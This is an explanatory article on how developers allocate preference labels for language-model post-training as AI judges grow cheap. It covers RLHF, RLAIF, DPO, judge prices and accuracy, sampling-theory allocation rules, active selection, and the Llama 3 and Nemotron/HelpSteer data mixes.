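# How developers allocate oversight when preference labels become cheap

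## What a preference label is and how its price fell

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models collect these labels in bulk for post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions usefully and declines dangerous requests. At first people supplied all the labels. Since late 2022, developers have given a growing share of the work to AI judges, which are language models that read both answers and pick one. The cheapest judges now cost less than a thousandth as much as a person. The same budget therefore buys far more labels, and developers must decide whether to spread them evenly across every kind of prompt, concentrate them on hard and rare prompts, or label more of the prompts already in the queue.

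### Comparing two answers

The two answers being compared usually come from the model in training or a closely related one. Models differ in how they phrase things, and a label is most informative when the answers resemble those the model writes. A labeller reads both answers and marks a preference, often on a scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Developers commonly discard the degree of preference and keep only which answer won. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that these methods use comparisons because it is far easier for both people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A pair can be useful even when both answers are wrong, as long as one is less wrong than the other.

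An AI judge can produce preference labels from written instructions. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave their judge a description of a good summary, a Reddit post and two summaries of it, and asked it to explain which summary was better. They then fed the explanation back in and measured the probability that the judge's next word would be "1" or "2". This gives a graded label, such as 0.6 to 0.4. They ran every pair in both orders, at twice the cost, and averaged the results, because AI judges tend to favour one position over the other. Their largest judge chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so in 56%.

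### What training does with the labels

The classic use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two steps. The developer first trains a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, its score for the answer. No labeller ever supplies such a number. The reward model has to infer it from comparisons, and it does so through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

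P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The formula uses only the gap of 1.5 to give A an 82% chance of winning, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result. Training penalises the model by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's actual choice. If the labeller chose A, the penalty is 0.20 and the scores barely move, but if the labeller chose B, the penalty is 1.70 and the push on the scores is about four and a half times as strong. A label therefore adds very little when the reward model already ranks the pair correctly and confidently, which is one reason developers care about which pairs they label.

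In the second step, the language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps prevent strange, badly written text that still scores well.

When an AI judge supplies the labels, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lambert traces the term to Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which a language model used a written principle to pick the better of two answers. Lee and colleagues compared RLAIF with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those of the model before reinforcement learning 71% of the time, and the RLHF model's 73% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The results were this close even though the reward model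 trained on AI labels agreed with held-out human preferences less often than the one trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3%).

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the reward model and trains on the same file of prompts, winners and losers. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the score r(A) with

β × ln( p(A) / p₀(A) )

where p(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer A, p₀(A) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. Lowering the penalty now means changing the language model itself, so that winners become more likely and losers less likely relative to where they started. For the question of where labels go, the two methods differ in one practical way. A reward model can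 score answers to prompts that nobody has labelled. DPO learns only from the pairs in the file, so choosing which prompts to label is the same as choosing which prompts to train on.

### The price in 2023 and the price now

Lee and colleagues estimated the price of an AI label and a human label from public 2023 rates. Their prompt to the AI judge averaged 830 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies bill), and the judge's written explanation averaged 61. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. The judge assessed each pair twice, so a label cost 2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000, or $0.057, which they rounded to $0.06. For human labels, they used Google Cloud's annotation rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. A post with its two summaries averaged 304 words, which gives $0.67 per label. The estimates exclude annotator training, any premium for experts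 and the cost of setting up the AI judge.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) reported a much wider gap in *HRLAIF*, a study from Tencent. They collected nine answers to each prompt, which makes 36 possible pairs. Labelling one prompt with the model behind the early ChatGPT cost 0.32 yuan. Human labelling, with three annotators on every pair, cost 6.3 yuan per pair. They put the human total at "approximately ¥150" per prompt, but 36 pairs at 6.3 yuan each come to 227 yuan. Human labelling therefore cost somewhere between 470 and 710 times as much as AI labelling.

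Those numbers are out of date because both studies priced models that have long been superseded. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict with probabilities and no text. Its list price at the time of testing was $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. Reading the same 830-token prompt in both orders takes 1,660 tokens and costs $0.00007. A million comparisons would cost about $70, compared with $57,000 for GPT-4 in 2023.

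The price of the best judges has fallen much more slowly. Li, Miao and colleagues measured $12.18 per 1,000 judgments for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged over three kinds of task, or about 2.4 cents to compare a pair in both orders. The prompts differ from those of 2023, so the comparison is rough, but the price of a top judge seems to have a little more than halved in three years, while the price of a passable one fell about 800-fold.

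Human labels have, if anything, become more expensive. Lambert puts a human preference label "as of 2026" at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. That range is for human labellers in general, with specialists presumably towards the top, and teams that want labels in mathematics or programming have to book specialists weeks ahead. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, which would buy 50,000 comparisons at $10 a label, and buyers can expect to discard a good part of the early batches.

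### Cheap labels and reliable labels

All of these prices count right and wrong labels alike. How much a reliable label costs depends on the comparison, as the scores that Li, Miao and colleagues obtained for Jev and GPT-6 Astra on standard tests make plain:

| Test | What the judge must do | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pick the better answer in chat, safety and reasoning | 92.5% | 92.5% |
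| RM-Bench, matched style | Spot a subtle error when both answers look alike | 85.4% | 91.8% |
| RM-Bench, hard | Reject a wrong answer that is more elaborately written | 76.6% | 90.1% |
| JudgeBench | Find the correct answer in maths, code, logic or expert knowledge | 78.6% | 93.1% |
| RewardBench 2 | Pick the best of four answers (guessing gives 25%) | 73.0% | 75.0% |

The last row covers only 100 of the 1,865 items that *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports for the full benchmark, so its two-point gap means little. The tie in the first row slightly overstates Jev's performance relative to GPT-6. When a person re-examined a sample of the disputed RewardBench pairs without seeing the judges' verdicts, GPT-6 came out three points ahead.

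Jev roughly matches GPT-6 when the text makes the verdict plain, and falls behind when the judge has to work something out. Li, Miao and colleagues also sorted the items by how many of 13 other AI judges got them wrong. On the 3,286 items that all 13 got right, Jev scored 99.8% and GPT-6 99.7%. On items that six to nine of them got wrong, Jev trailed GPT-6 by 15 points. On the 311 items that at least ten got wrong, both scored 9.6%, though many of the benchmark's labels for those items are questionable.

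*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found the same pattern across vendors. It tested 21 judges, including GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million tokens read and Claude Opus 4.6 at $5. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat comparisons with human verdicts, Opus agreed with people 84.8% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 80.9%. On JudgeBench, which has more difficult comparisons, Opus scored 95.6% and GPT-4o-mini 67.6%, where random guessing would score about 50%. The model that cost 33 times as much therefore did about four points better on ordinary comparisons and 28 points better on difficult ones. Price is only a loose guide to accuracy, though, since the open model GPT-oss 120B also cost $0.15 and scored 85.4% on JudgeBench.

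Developers can reduce the cost of reliable labels by using a strong judge only when a cheap one is unsure. Li, Miao and colleagues accepted the verdict of Jev, the cheap judge, when its stated probability cleared a preset threshold, and sent the remaining pairs to GPT-6. On 1,610 fresh pairs, this scheme sent 31% to GPT-6 and beat GPT-6 alone by 0.9 points at 41% of its fee. The saving shrinks as the material gets harder. The scheme cost 27% of GPT-6's fee on RewardBench, but on two new sets of correctness questions it sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the fee.

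In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report less benefit from second opinions. They compared Jev with other AI judges on tasks such as grading learner essays, using human ratings as the standard. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, the other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, whereas independent mistakes would have matched about half the time. Even with the best possible thresholds, passing doubtful cases to another AI judge beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. The two results are compatible because a stronger model can solve a maths problem that a weaker one couldn't solve, but neither can work out a rating convention that nobody wrote down. This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a good deal of bias. Buying more labels averages out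 noise but doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share.

On some pairs of answers, "reliable" has no settled meaning. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeProfile* that the open model Qwen3.5-397B scored 85.7% on JudgeBench but only 63.7% on preference labels from Arena-Expert, which record which answer someone liked better. They then had seven people judge 21 pairs on which AI judges had split. Any two people agreed on the better answer 57.6% of the time, but they agreed 92.8% of the time on particulars such as which answer was more specific. They saw the same qualities but weighed them differently. For pairs like these, a more expensive judge may not give better labels, and the developer has to decide whose priorities the labels should follow.

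Unreliable labels can make a model worse in ways that a headline score doesn't show. In the Tencent experiment, the AI judge's labels were right 78% of the time on open questions, 56% on maths and 48% on multiple-choice questions. After the model was trained on them, human evaluators preferred its answers more often in head-to-head comparisons, but the share of its answers they found satisfactory fell by 4.58%. Its style had improved, but its answers had become less correct. Li, Xiao and colleagues then had the judge check final answers against known solutions before comparing the reasoning. Label accuracy rose to 80% on maths and 82% on multiple choice, the labelling cost rose from 0.32 to 0.35 yuan per prompt, and the share of satisfactory answers rose by 2.08%. The added reliability was cheap because the right answers already existed; where they don't, somebody has to produce them.

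### Three choices and three outcomes

A developer who orders preference labels makes three choices. The first is which prompts to use, such as a random sample of user traffic or a set weighted towards mathematics or dangerous requests. The second is which pair of answers to compare. Two samples from the same model may be nearly identical, whereas a strong model's answer is easy to judge against a weak model's. The third is the labeller, which could be a cheap or expensive judge, a crowd worker or a specialist.

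When labels get cheaper, the extra ones can end up in three places. In an even spread, every kind of prompt gets more labels in proportion to its share of the prompt pool, the full set from which the developer draws. Under concentration, hard or rare cases get more than their share. The third outcome is more of the ordinary prompts, which models and judges mostly handle well already, while hard and rare cases stay roughly where they were. Take an invented pool that is 90% ordinary, 9% hard and 1% rare, and a developer who used to buy 1,000 labels in those proportions and can now afford 10,000:

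| | Ordinary | Hard | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price fell | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Even spread | 9,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Concentration (one version) | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| More of the ordinary prompts | 9,900 | 90 | 10 |

An even spread still helps the rare cases, since a model can learn more from 100 labels than from ten. With the split in the last row, the rare cases are no better off after a tenfold increase in labelling. Sampling theory has a formula for the best way to split a budget, but developers also consider convenience, and ordinary prompts are the easiest to get.

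A developer can spread oversight evenly at one step of a pipeline and concentrate it at another. For example, they might draw prompts in proportion to traffic, keep only pairs of answers that score close together, and pay specialists to label the few pairs on which two AI judges disagree. The prompts are then evenly spread, but the pairs and the expensive labellers are concentrated on hard cases, so counting only the prompts would miss most of the targeting.

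## How a lower price should change what gets labelled

Survey statisticians have long had a rule for splitting a sampling budget between groups that differ in size, variability and cost. The rule aims to estimate an average as precisely as possible, which is a narrower goal than training a good model. It is still a useful starting point because it shows the effect of a change in price alone.

### The textbook rule

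Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model's answers beat the old model's across the whole prompt pool. They divide the pool into groups, label a random sample from each, and average the results, weighting each group by its share of the pool. Three numbers matter for each group: its share of the pool (W), the price of one label (c), and the spread of outcomes within the group (S, the standard deviation). When the outcome is a win or a loss, S is √(p(1−p)), where p is the new model's win rate. S is therefore 0.5 when the new model wins half the time and 0.3 when it wins 90% of the time.

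Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, proves that a fixed budget gives the most precise estimate when the number of labels in each group is proportional to

W × S / √c

Jerzy Neyman published the equal-price version in 1934, and the rule is usually called Neyman allocation. A group with n labels adds W²S²/n to the variance of the overall estimate (the square of its standard error). One more label reduces the variance by about W²S²/n², so at a price of c per label, one more dollar reduces it by about W²S²/(c × n²). If a dollar reduced the variance more in one group than in another, the developer could gain by moving money to that group. At the best split, an extra dollar therefore reduces the variance equally in every group, which happens only when n is proportional to W × S / √c. Spending on each group is c × n, so it is proportional to W × S × √c. When the price of one group's labels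 falls, that group should get a larger share of the labels and a smaller share of the money.

As an example, Cochran estimates the total 1930 population of 64 large American cities from a sample of 24. The 16 largest cities vary far more in size than the other 48. A plain random sample has a standard error of 2.4 million people, on a true total of 19.6 million. Sampling the two groups in proportion (six large cities and 18 smaller ones) reduces the error to 1.4 million. Taking 12 from each, which is almost exactly the allocation Neyman's rule gives, reduces it to 1.0 million.

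### A $10,000 budget at three sets of prices

Take a pool in which 90% of prompts are ordinary, with a spread of 0.3, and 10% are hard, with a spread of 0.5. The developer has $10,000. The lecture notes *Optimum Allocation* (2025) give the total number of labels to buy as the budget times the sum of W × S / √c over the groups, divided by the sum of W × S × √c. The rule then divides that total between the two groups:

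| Price per label | Ordinary labels | Hard labels | Hard share of labels | Hard share of spending | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both $1 | 8,440 | 1,560 | 16% | 16% | 0.32 |
| Ordinary $0.01, hard $1 | 350,600 | 6,500 | 2% | 65% | 0.08 |
| Both $0.01 | 843,750 | 156,250 | 16% | 16% | 0.03 |

If both prices fall a hundredfold, the developer buys a hundred times as many labels of each kind, in the same proportions as before. If only ordinary labels get cheaper, hard labels fall from 16% to 2% of all labels but rise from 16% to 65% of spending. The number of hard labels quadruples even though their price hasn't changed, because ordinary labels no longer take up most of the budget.

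Most of a developer's labels can therefore go to one kind of prompt while most of its spending goes to another. A developer who reports that 98% of its labels went to ordinary prompts may have neglected the hard ones, or may have spent two thirds of its budget on them. The middle row also best matches what has happened to prices, since passable AI judges have become far cheaper and human specialists have not.

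In the case shown in the middle row, a developer could easily buy too few hard labels or too many. One who kept buying 1,560 hard labels and spent the rest of the budget on ordinary ones would get about 844,000 ordinary labels and a standard error of 0.13 points, two thirds larger than it needs to be. Nearly all of the remaining error would come from the hard prompts. An even spread, with 10% of labels still on hard prompts, would buy too many hard labels. At $1 each, they would take 92% of the budget and leave only 83,000 ordinary labels, and the error would be 0.11 points.

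When prices are equal, the exact split matters much less. In the first row, proportional allocation (9,000 ordinary labels and 1,000 hard ones) needs only 3.5% more labels to be as precise as the best split. *Optimum Allocation* notes that the two splits are identical when every group has the same price and spread. A developer who pays the same price for every label loses little by sampling each group in proportion to its size, at least when estimating an average.

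### Cheap labels on everything, expensive labels on some

The example assumes that a cheap label on an ordinary prompt is as good as an expensive one. Often it isn't, and a developer may prefer to run the AI judge on every item and pay people to check a sample. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how large that sample should be. If V is the variance of the human ratings and E is the AI judge's average squared error against them, the best share of items to send to people is

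√( (AI price / human price) × E / (V − E) )

If V = 0.25, E = 0.05, human labels cost $1 and AI labels cost one cent, the formula gives 5% as the share of items that people should check. A budget of $10,000 then pays for AI labels on about 167,000 items and human labels on 8,300 of them. If the AI price falls another hundredfold, the share that people check drops to 0.5%, but the budget covers almost two million items, and people label 9,800 of them. Human labels then take 98% of the money, up from 83%. The standard error falls by only 15%, because uncertainty about the judge's mistakes now limits precision, and only human labels can reduce that uncertainty.

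When some items are harder for the judge than others, Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend having a person check each item with a probability proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it. Every item above a certain expected error goes to a person. If the judge is poor enough overall, the best policy is to ignore it and pay only for human labels.

In an experiment in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the cheap judge cost about a sixteenth as much as the stronger model that served as the standard. By the formula, about 17% of items should have had the expensive label for the lowest variance, but the experiment deliberately used 5% to save money. It still ranked systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of using expensive labels throughout.

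All these rules depend on the spread within each group or the size of the judge's errors, which nobody knows before labelling starts. One workaround, in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), is to use the judge's own uncertainty as a guess. If the judge gives a probability s that an answer is good, s(1−s) stands in for the unknown variance, and groups with many uncertain verdicts get more human labels. If the judge is confidently wrong about a group, that group will get too few. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) treats the choice between several AI judges similarly. The prices are known, and the developer learns the variances as the labels come in.

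Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, also learn how difficult each task is while spending the budget. They tested their method on a 68-question survey for which a language model had predicted each person's answers. The variance left after using the predictions differed tenfold between questions, but the method needed at most 4.5% fewer human labels than an even split to reach the same accuracy. The saving was small partly because the rule uses the square root of the variance, so a question with ten times the variance gets only about three times the labels. In a synthetic test with larger differences, the method saved up to 22.7% of labels. Gains were larger in constructed cases where the questions also differed in price and importance, with error falling by up to 40%.

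### Rare cases

Labelling prompts at random does little for rare cases, even when labels become very cheap. If a kind of prompt makes up 0.1% of the pool, 10,000 random labels will include about ten such prompts, and an unlucky sample may include only four. With 100,000 labels, there will be about 100. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so ten times as many labels makes them only about 3.2 times smaller. If the model fails on 20% of these rare prompts, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 13 percentage points with ten cases and four points with 100.

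Neyman allocation barely improves on this. If the rare prompts have a spread of 0.5 and all the others 0.3, the rule assigns the rare ones 17 labels out of 10,000 instead of ten. It is designed to estimate the overall average, which is hardly affected by a thousandth of the pool. Cochran advises anyone who needs a reliable figure for a subgroup to treat it as a separate population with its own sample size. A developer can also decide that a rare failure matters more than its frequency suggests. Weighting each rare prompt a hundred times as heavily would raise the group's allocation from 17 labels to about 1,430. No formula can supply that weight, because it depends on how much harm the failure does.

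Suppose the developer wants to estimate the failure rate on the rare prompts with a standard error of two percentage points. This takes about 400 rare cases, which means labelling 400,000 random prompts, at a cost of $400,000 if each label costs $1. At $70 per million comparisons, the price of the cheapest judge in the previous section, the same labels cost $28. Random labelling is therefore affordable, but it works only if the cheap judge can recognise the rare failure and the pool is large enough. A pool of 50,000 prompts holds only about 50 rare cases, and labelling it again won't produce any more. To get more, the developer has to search for rare cases or write them, then weight the results by each type of prompt's true share before reporting an average.

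### Why active selection favours near-ties

Developers can also choose individual comparisons rather than groups of prompts. Active selection does this by using the reward model's current predictions to decide which pair to label next. The usual argument for it starts from p, the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to one answer beating the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a formula for Fisher information, which measures how much the developer learns about the scores from a single label. It is p(1−p) multiplied by a term for how much the two answers differ in the features that the reward model uses.

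The first factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A label on an even contest is therefore worth nearly three labels on a 90–10 contest and about 25 on a 99–1 contest. The second factor matters too, because two answers that are nearly identical in wording are also a near-tie, but a label on them carries almost no information because the reward model has almost no difference to learn from.

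Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, built a more exact theory on the idea that labels should go to near-ties. In their setup, the developer must identify the preferred answer in every pair of a fixed collection, with high probability and as few labels as possible. For each pair, the labels so far give a confidence interval for the score gap. Zhao and Jun point out that the width of this interval is a poor guide on its own, although many earlier methods label the pairs with the widest intervals. The first answer clearly wins if the interval runs from 1 to 5, but the winner is still unknown if it runs from −0.2 to 0.3, even though that interval is much narrower.

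Their design therefore divides each pair's uncertainty by the size of its score gap and spreads the labels to make the largest such ratio as small as possible. They proved that the number of labels needed depends mainly on the square of that ratio, and they proved a lower bound on the number needed by any method that meets the same standard of reliability. Leaving aside logarithmic factors and fixed constants, the main term in their method's label count is at most 1/(8κ) times the lower bound, where κ is the value of p(1−p) for the most lopsided pair in the collection. This factor is about 1.4 if no pair is more lopsided than 90–10. It rises to about 13 with pairs as lopsided as 99–1, which makes the guarantee much weaker.

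The full design requires solving an optimisation problem in every round, so Zhao and Jun also offer a simple version, which labels the pair with the largest value of

uncertainty − |estimated score gap|

They compared the simple rule with a width-based method on an idealised collection of d pairs that share no features, so a label on one pair gives no information about the others. One pair has a small score gap, ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. Settling the close pair takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. The width-based method keeps labelling all the pairs in turn until that pair is settled, which takes about d/ε² labels. The simple rule drops each pair once its winner is clear, and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 labels for the width-based method and 200 for the simple rule, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

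However, the estimated gap alone is not enough to decide which pairs to label. Uncertainty sampling, a common shortcut, always labels the pair whose estimated gap is closest to zero. Zhao and Jun tested it on 100 synthetic pairs, 60 with large gaps and 40 with small gaps and closely related features. It used its labels on the 40 close pairs, and those labels gave little information about the features that decided the other 60. After 20,000 labels, it had settled fewer pairs than random sampling had.

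### Noise and bias in near-ties

Labels are also noisiest on near-ties. At p = 0.5, a second labeller contradicts the first half the time. At p = 0.55, a developer needs about 270 independent labels to be 95% sure that the majority has picked the right answer, whereas at p = 0.9 three are enough. The information formula already accounts for this noise, but only if every label is an independent draw from one shared set of preferences. When people weigh the same qualities differently, as they did in the JudgeProfile experiment, a near-tie may have no single right label.

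A biased judge has the most influence on near-ties, so a developer who uses one and selects near-ties is choosing the pairs that the bias affects most. For example, if an AI judge favours whichever answer comes first by 0.4 on the score scale, the first answer's chance of winning an even contest rises from 50% to 60%. If the first answer would win 90% of the time without the bias, its chance rises only to 93%. A small bias changes the probability by roughly the size of the bias times p(1−p), where p is the first answer's chance of winning without it. This is the same factor that makes near-ties informative.

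Checking the judge against people beforehand may not solve this. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show that a judge can look well calibrated on a random sample because its errors cancel out. For example, it might overrate long answers to programming questions and underrate them in casual chat. If active selection then picks mostly programming questions, the errors no longer cancel.

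Du and colleagues tested several rules for choosing which pairs to label, using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, and labels from 17 AI judges. They measured regret, meaning how far a model trained on the learned scores would depart from one trained on scores fitted to human votes. Choosing the most uncertain pairs gave a regret of 13.42 (in thousandths), worse than both the 4.88 for random pairs and the 8.86 for the starting reward model, which had received no new labels. Rules that also considered which features the model would learn from a pair did better than random selection, with regret below 3. The best result, 1.99, came from a rule that also discounted pairs whose labels might reflect the judge's bias.

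### Estimating well and training well

The same experiment shows that reducing regret is a different aim from predicting human choices more accurately. The best rule had 59% less regret than random selection, but its reward model predicted held-out human choices only 0.05 percentage points more accurately, a difference that could be chance. Some errors in a reward model hardly affect what the trained model does. For example, misranking a near-tie can do little harm because the two answers are almost equally good. Zhao and Jun count every misranked pair equally in their theory, and they leave open how a better reward model leads to a better language model.

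The best allocation differs even among statistical aims. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) considers a developer who labels prompts to decide whether to adopt an update. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the update's average effect, but it can put too few labels on the prompts that most delay the decision.

Training is even less like estimating an average. In the $10,000 example, Neyman's formula would assign most labels to ordinary prompts because they make up most of the pool, even if the model already answers them well and has little left to learn from them. When estimating an average, the developer can also correct an uneven sample afterwards by restoring each group's weight. In DPO, a file full of near-ties or dangerous requests directly changes the model's behaviour. The developer may want that change, but can't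 use Neyman's formula to decide how large it should be.

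## Llama 3 and Nemotron 3: where bought human comparisons went

Sampling theory can help developers decide how to split a labelling budget, but they rarely publish the split they chose. Lambert calls collecting human preference data one of the most opaque parts of training a model. Meta and NVIDIA are partial exceptions. Meta published a breakdown of the human comparisons used to train Llama 3, its 2024 family of language models. NVIDIA has released datasets of human comparisons that it uses for its Nemotron models, and has described how it adds AI labels to them.

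### Llama 3: mostly general chat

Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds and collected new human comparisons in each. Annotators held conversations with the models, and at each turn they compared answers from two different versions. They marked how much better the winner was on a four-step scale, and sometimes edited it to improve it further. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the share of comparisons in each category. It also gives the mix for supervised fine-tuning, the step in each round that trains the model to imitate good answers:

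| Kind of prompt | Human comparisons | Fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Coding | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Exam-like questions | no separate category | 8.1% |
| Long documents | no separate category | 0.1% |

General English made up a far larger share of the human comparisons than of the fine-tuning examples. Models wrote most of the fine-tuning examples, and Meta could check many of those automatically, for instance by running the code. Meta acknowledged that intensive human annotation could in theory have fixed Llama 3's coding problems, but it relied heavily on synthetic examples (more than 2.7 million) because they were cheaper and didn't depend on annotators' expertise. Meta used almost no human work for long documents because reading them is slow and tedious. Its DPO comparisons contained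 only short texts, and Meta found that this did no harm as long as the fine-tuned model already handled long documents well.

The category that made up 82% of the comparisons included knowledge questions and instructions that the model had to follow exactly, so those comparisons weren't necessarily easy. Meta also made the prompts more complex after each round, to target areas where the model lagged. In mathematics, it listed skills, found the ones on which Llama 3 did badly, and asked people to write prompts for those. Meta's table sorts comparisons by topic, so it doesn't show how much of this targeting took place within each category.

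It also can't show how the money was spent. If a general English comparison cost $1 and every other kind cost $10, roughly the range Lambert gives for human labels in 2026, the 18% of comparisons outside general English would have taken 69% of the budget.

For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs in which the annotator had rated the winner "better" or "significantly better", and it discarded pairs with similar answers. It therefore paid people to judge many near-ties, the pairs usually chosen in active selection, and then didn't use their labels. This may be sensible, given how noisy labels on near-ties are.

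Meta also used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade coding examples for correctness and style, and at first kept only those with full marks. The model's benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of challenging prompts. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. A developer who applies one quality standard to all its data may unintentionally shift it towards easy prompts, because good answers to those are easier to get.

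### HelpSteer3: more specialists, and more general chat too

NVIDIA's human comparisons come mainly from its public HelpSteer datasets. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA prioritized quality over volume and released only about ten thousand pairs of answers, a tenth as many as some earlier datasets. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added direct preferences between the answers, and NVIDIA trained only on pairs for which annotators had a confident preference. The preference dataset covered 9,125 pairs and excluded prompts about code or in languages other than English.

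Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, expanded the collection to 40,476 pairs and hired annotators with particular skills for more than half of them:

| Kind of prompt | Pairs | Share | Requirement for annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | No specialist requirement |
| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | Work experience in software |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 19.9% | Fluency in the language |
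| Science, technology, engineering and maths | 4,918 | 12.2% | A relevant degree |

NVIDIA moved its labelling towards specialist fields without cutting back on general chat. HelpSteer3 has twice as many general pairs as HelpSteer2-Preference had in total, plus about 21,800 specialist pairs, which account for 70% of the increase in size. Wang, Zeng and colleagues explain that people now bring models a wider range of challenging tasks, and that useful feedback on those tasks requires expertise.

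Within the code and multilingual categories, however, the share of each programming or human language roughly matches its share in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered. Python therefore accounts for 38% of the code pairs and Bash for 1%, or about 90 pairs. Indonesian has about 170 pairs. Specialist prompts aren't necessarily difficult, either. The ShareGPT conversations date from before April 2023, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the multilingual prompts are relatively simple because users expected less of the models then. They took the general and scientific prompts from a newer collection and sampled them by topic and complexity.

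NVIDIA used more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five of them judged each pair of answers, and NVIDIA kept the three judgments that agreed most. If those three still differed widely, it dropped the pair. This removed careless work, but also pairs that competent people judge differently because they have different priorities. NVIDIA also filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and answers, so the human data contains almost nothing about dangerous requests.

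The reward models trained on HelpSteer3 scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the best earlier results for reward models. The earlier models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the specialist pairs and how much from size and quality.

### Nemotron 3: AI comparisons on the same prompts

NVIDIA used these human labels to produce far more AI labels. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained an AI judge on HelpSteer3, on a subset of about 140,000 public votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and on synthetic safety pairs. The judge reasons about both answers before scoring them.

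During reinforcement learning, Nano generated 16 answers to each of 128 prompts at every training step. Comparing every pair of answers would have taken 120 comparisons per prompt. NVIDIA instead arranged the answers in a circle and had the judge compare each with the next, which took 16 comparisons per prompt, or 2,048 per step. After 20 steps, the judge had made more comparisons than people had made for all of HelpSteer3, counting each pair once.

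All these comparisons used the same set of prompts that the judge was trained on. At this step, cheap labels gave NVIDIA more judgments, on new answers, but didn't widen the range of prompts.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a separate NVIDIA project, explain why a developer might stay with familiar prompts. When prompts differed from those in the reward model's training data, its scores were often misleading and training became unstable or collapsed. They therefore took the prompts for this stage from the reward model's training data. On this evidence, somebody has to label a few examples of a new kind of prompt before a reward model can score it usefully.

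Wang, Lee and colleagues also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, because programs can check those answers more reliably than a reward model can score them. When they left the maths prompts in, performance on AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition, fell by 2%. Later stages trained the model on maths and programming with automatic checks instead of preference labels. NVIDIA did much the same for Nano, which trained on roughly 350,000 tasks that programs or AI judges could mark. NVIDIA did select these tasks by difficulty, dropping those the model already solved every time and moving from easier to harder ones during training.

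Labels on ordinary prompts can still help with hard tasks. In the Nemotron-Cascade experiments, the preference stage included no code prompts, but it raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench v6, a test of competitive programming, from 56.7% to 67.3%. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to shorter and less repetitive reasoning, which helps the model finish within its length limit. The same stage cut the model's score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, from 66.3% to 45.5%, and they needed another stage of training to reverse the drop. The topics of the labelled prompts therefore don't reliably predict which abilities will change.

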